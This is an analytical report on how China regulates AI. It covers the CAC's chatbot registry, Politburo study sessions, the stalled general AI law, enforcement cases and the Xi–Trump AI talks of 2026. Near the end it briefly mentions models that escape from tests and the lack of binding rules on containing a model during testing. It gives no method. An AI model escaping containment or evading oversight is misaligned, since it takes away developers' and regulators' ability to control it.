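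The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But in recent years China has also used the list to protect technologies that give it leverage over other countries, and an export ban does not stop a developer from using a dangerous model within China. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download.

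### How technical knowledge reaches the top

The Politburo, the two dozen officials who lead the Communist Party, holds regular study sessions of about two hours on subjects that Xi Jinping considers a priority. In October 2018, Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who also directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, taught a session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, taught the next on AI in April 2025. At that session, Xi called for new AI laws, better monitoring of risks, and Chinese-made chips and software, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

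Two sessions in six and a half years cannot have taught the leaders much about machine learning. The sessions probably serve mainly to show the rest of the government what matters. Sheehan finds no sign that Xi directed the details of the AI rules the way he directed the closure of cities during the pandemic. In a 2018 speech, Xi said that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and left officials to work out what that meant.

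Most expertise enters at a lower level. The CAC drafts its rules with help from universities and from research institutes under other ministries, especially the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows one idea from research to regulation. Sociologists had studied how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers to ride dangerously fast. A magazine article that drew on their work caused public anger in 2020, and within about a year the CAC had added protections for couriers to its draft rules on recommendation algorithms.

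When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, the officials reportedly understood so little that company staff resorted to metaphors. The officials learned partly by running the registry. China wrote rules first and let its regulators learn from enforcing them, whereas Rishi Sunak's government wanted to test models before it wrote a law.

Engineers used to dominate China's leadership. All nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, that took office in 2002 had trained in engineering or geology. Of the seven appointed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch, three had studied engineering. Xi studied chemical engineering, Premier Li Qiang studied agricultural machinery, and Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, studied metal processing. The quick AI rules therefore came from a leadership with fewer engineers than before, and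 a chemical engineering degree from the 1970s would be little help in judging a language model anyway.

### The general AI law

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would prepare a draft AI law for the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Three and a half years later China has no such law. In March 2026 the legislature's annual report promised only more research on AI legislation (Cao and Jiang, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*, 2026). In May the State Council promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law but left AI off its list of 14 draft laws to submit that year (National Law Review, *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026).

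Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, repeated the promise on 3 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He also promised safety standards for every stage of a model's life.

The legislature can act when leaders want it to. Its March report also promised a law against cross-border corruption, and lawmakers passed it in November. At the same meeting they ratified an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The delay on an AI law therefore looks deliberate. Regulators prefer narrow rules that each address one problem, which The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls a "small-incision" approach. A broad law might also burden companies that the government wants to catch up with American rivals.

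### Does the speed count?

China's regulators moved quickly partly because they needed no vote in the legislature. China has spent longer working on a general AI law than the EU spent passing its AI Act, and it has not yet submitted a draft. The White House acted even faster against Anthropic's models, also without a vote, but its order was temporary and covered one company. The Chinese measures cover every public chatbot and are still in force.

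Without a vote, the rules also face less public challenge, though there is some debate. After the CAC published its draft rules on AI companion services, Chen He, a compliance manager at a securities firm, wrote that they placed "very high compliance obligations" on companies, according to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. But critics can argue about costs far more safely than about censorship, and no opposition party or independent court can challenge the political controls in the rules.

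Outsiders also see little of the enforcement. In the first half of 2024 the authorities punished several website operators for offering access to unregistered services such as ChatGPT, according to Feng, in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. In April 2026 the CAC announced action against three apps, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label AI-made content. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists the measures as inquiries, orders to fix the problem and warnings. The CAC's public count of registered services leaves out the number it refused, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the checks are.

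Companies' behaviour is better evidence because users can see it. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao chatbots suspended their agent features around the time the companion rules took effect, but does not say that the rules were the reason.

The softening of the 2023 draft is a weaker objection. Regulators improved the rules by dropping a requirement that no company could meet, although dropping the ban on profiling helped companies and harmed users. Frequent rule changes can confuse companies, but they let regulators correct mistakes, which is close to what David Collingridge recommended.

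The most serious objection is that China moved fast mostly on regulating content. The Communist Party had long controlled what people could read online, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already had staff, working habits and a registry that it could extend to chatbots. It had nothing similar to build on for models that escape from tests or help with cyberattacks, and China has been about as slow as the United States to address those risks.

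### China's account of the Trump talks

In September 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its readout, China also pledged more cooperation on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the more specific claim that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI.

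Xi had used similar words about human control at a conference in Shanghai in July, so he did not invent them for Trump. But he had other reasons to be friendly. Washington had just tightened its limits on chip sales to China, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Beijing's warmth towards Trump as its best hope of stopping further limits. Neither side announced a binding commitment on AI.

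### The four facts

When the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, Xi was 70 and Li Qiang was 64. Both had studied engineering, and Xi also has a doctorate in law. Little is public about the ages or training of the mid-level officials who did most of the drafting.

The CAC could call on its own standards body and cybersecurity response centre, institutes under other ministries, university researchers, and the companies themselves.

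The CAC has legal authority to keep a chatbot from the public until it is registered, inspect its training data and algorithms, suspend it, and have foreign services blocked.

China's generative AI measures came eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, and the first reported penalties followed roughly five to ten months later. After OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, China's only new binding step aimed at such models was the registration of exports, which began a little under three months later. As of early December 2026, China had no binding rule on how developers must contain a model during testing.
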